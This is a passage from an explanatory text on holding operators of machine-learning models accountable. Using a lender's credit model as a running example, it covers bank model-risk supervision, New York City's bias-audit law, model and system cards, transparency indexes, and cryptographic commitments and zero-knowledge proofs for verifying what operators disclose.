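| Instructions and oversight (Articles 13 and 14) | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | Partial dependence plots, 0.65 |

RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to extract if-then rules from a model. Methods that explain only one decision at a time, such as anchors, cannot be used to meet the documentation duty.

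The researchers warn that the scores do not prove legal compliance. The scores are also less precise than their two decimal places suggest. A method with the lowest rating on every property would still score 0.20, because the calculation divides the ratings by 5 without first subtracting 1. Varying the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not change the order of the methods, but the researchers did not report a similar test of the ratings. SHAP's top ratings for faithfulness are based on exact values, whereas most software approximates them.

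For an operator that retrains its model, the bigger gap is that none of the seven properties measures whether an explanation still holds after retraining. "Stability" in this study means that similar inputs to the same model get similar explanations. A neural network can do well on that measure and still have a different list of top inputs after next quarter's retraining. The documentation duty also covers much information that no explanation method can supply, such as why the lender built the system and how it tested it.

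### Bank supervision and a bias-audit law

Bank supervisors dealt with changing models long before neural networks became common. American regulators set the pattern in 2011 with guidance known as SR 11-7, which asked banks to keep an inventory of their models and to have people who had not built a model validate it. Validation meant checking that the design was sound, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its predictions with actual outcomes. The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed.

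Since May 2024, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied similar principles to banks that use their own models to calculate required capital. These banks must also make a senior manager responsible for the overall framework. This comes close to what Gillis and Simons want, because an identifiable person has to answer to a supervisor with real powers.

However, this supervision is mainly meant to protect banks from losses caused by bad models. A model that wrongly refuses reliable young borrowers may cost a bank little. Supervisors also usually keep their findings confidential, so applicants and journalists cannot use them.

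New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, relies on publicity instead. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have had the tool independently audited for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates. For tools that select people, the audit divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. The law covers sex, race and ethnicity in employment, but the same calculation would work for the lender. f₁ would approve 70% of young borrowers and 90% of old ones, so the ratio for the young is 0.78.

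The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool, although the figures might help someone sue under discrimination law. The audit does not test whether the tool predicts job performance. If the vendor retrains the tool a month after the audit, the published figures may describe a model no longer in use.

Compliance appears to be low. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether their tool does, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is violating the law or is exempt.

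Official enforcement has not filled this gap. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. A published bias figure is therefore of limited use for accountability unless someone checks which operators have to publish one.

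### Model cards and system cards

Many developers publish meta-level explanations without a specific legal duty to do so. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell and colleagues proposed the standard format, a short document called a model card. It describes a model's intended uses, training and test data, ethical concerns, known limitations, and performance, with separate results for relevant groups of people. The lender's card for f₁ would give the error rates for all borrowers, young borrowers and old borrowers.

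Most cards are less complete than this. In a 2024 study, Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. About three-quarters of the cards had a section on training, but fewer than one in five had one on limitations or on evaluation. Most cards therefore lacked information that an overseer would need to judge whether a model works and where it fails. The study checked whether sections were present, not whether their content was accurate.

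Companies that release large language models often publish longer documents called system cards. These cover the model together with its safeguards and report tests for dangerous abilities, bias and unwanted behaviour. Like model cards, they are meta-level explanations, but they vary greatly in detail. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI published extensive test results but withheld the model's size, how the dataset was built and the training method.

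The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by researchers at Stanford, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, but the researchers revised the indicators in between, so the fall does not measure a change in disclosure alone. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

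IBM's score shows that a developer can disclose far more than most do. But the index rewards disclosure rather than good results, so a company could score well by reporting that its model performs badly. This is a reasonable first step for an overseer, who can act more easily on a poor result that a company has published than on one it has withheld.

Timing also affects how useful a card is. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its model card about three weeks later, so early users could not at first read the developer's own account of its tests. If a developer changes a model without changing its name, the public card may describe an earlier version.

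### Checking that a disclosure is true

An operator can also make a reported explanation misleading without changing the decisions it is meant to explain. An overseer therefore needs ways to check the operator's claims independently.

Joshua Kroll and colleagues, whose work Coglianese and Lehr draw on, aim for procedural regularity, which means that an operator announces its rules and applies them to everyone. The lender would violate it by publishing test results for f₁ while using another model for some applicants. Kroll and colleagues propose cryptographic tools that could expose this without making the lender publish its model.

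One such tool is a commitment. Before using f₁, the lender adds a long random number r to the file that contains the weights and calculates

c = H(f₁, r),

where H is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. The lender publishes c. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, and nobody can feasibly find a different model that produces the same one. If a court later demands the model, the lender hands over f₁ and r, and the court recalculates the code. If the lender has changed even one digit of one weight, the codes will not match.

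A commitment alone doesn't show that the model gave a particular applicant a score of 0.23. The operator can show this with a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data that lets anyone verify, without seeing the weights, that the committed model produces this score from the applicant's inputs.

Besides committing to the model, the lender could commit to its training data, code and test loans before training, so that it could not quietly swap them afterwards. The regulator could also supply the random seed. Otherwise, the lender could train f₁ with 100 seeds, pick the model with the most favourable bias figures, and present it as the result of a single run.

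Proving that the lender really trained f₁ on the committed data takes much more computation than proving a single score. Kaizen, a system Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented in 2024, produces a zero-knowledge proof of a whole training run. For an image network with 10 million weights and batches of 16 examples, it took about 15 minutes to prove each update. At that rate, eight passes through 10,000 loans would require 5,000 updates and take about 52 days. Checking the finished proof takes a fraction of a second. Proving single outputs is already feasible for much larger models. zkLLM, also from 2024, could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes.

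A method that needs less computation, proof-of-learning, saves snapshots of the weights during training. An auditor picks some of the intervals between snapshots, repeats the training for those intervals and compares the results. Computers round numbers differently, so the repeated weights never match exactly and the auditor has to accept small deviations. Later researchers showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this tolerance to forge a training record with less computation than real training.

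For the lender's small network, cryptographic proofs of training are hardly necessary. A regulator with legal access could rerun the training, probably within minutes, and compare the scores on the held-out loans. Proofs are more useful where an overseer cannot see the data or the model, or where training takes too much computation to repeat. The largest language models are an example, but proving a full training run for them still takes far too much computation.

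Even a perfect proof covers only the calculation. If the lender deleted 500 defaults before it committed to the data, the proof would correctly show that it trained f₁ on the remaining loans. The lender could make such deletions easier to detect by committing to each loan record on the day it makes the loan. An auditor could then compare a random sample of bank transfers with the committed records. If 5% of the loans were missing from the records, a sample of 59 transfers would include at least one missing loan about 95% of the time.
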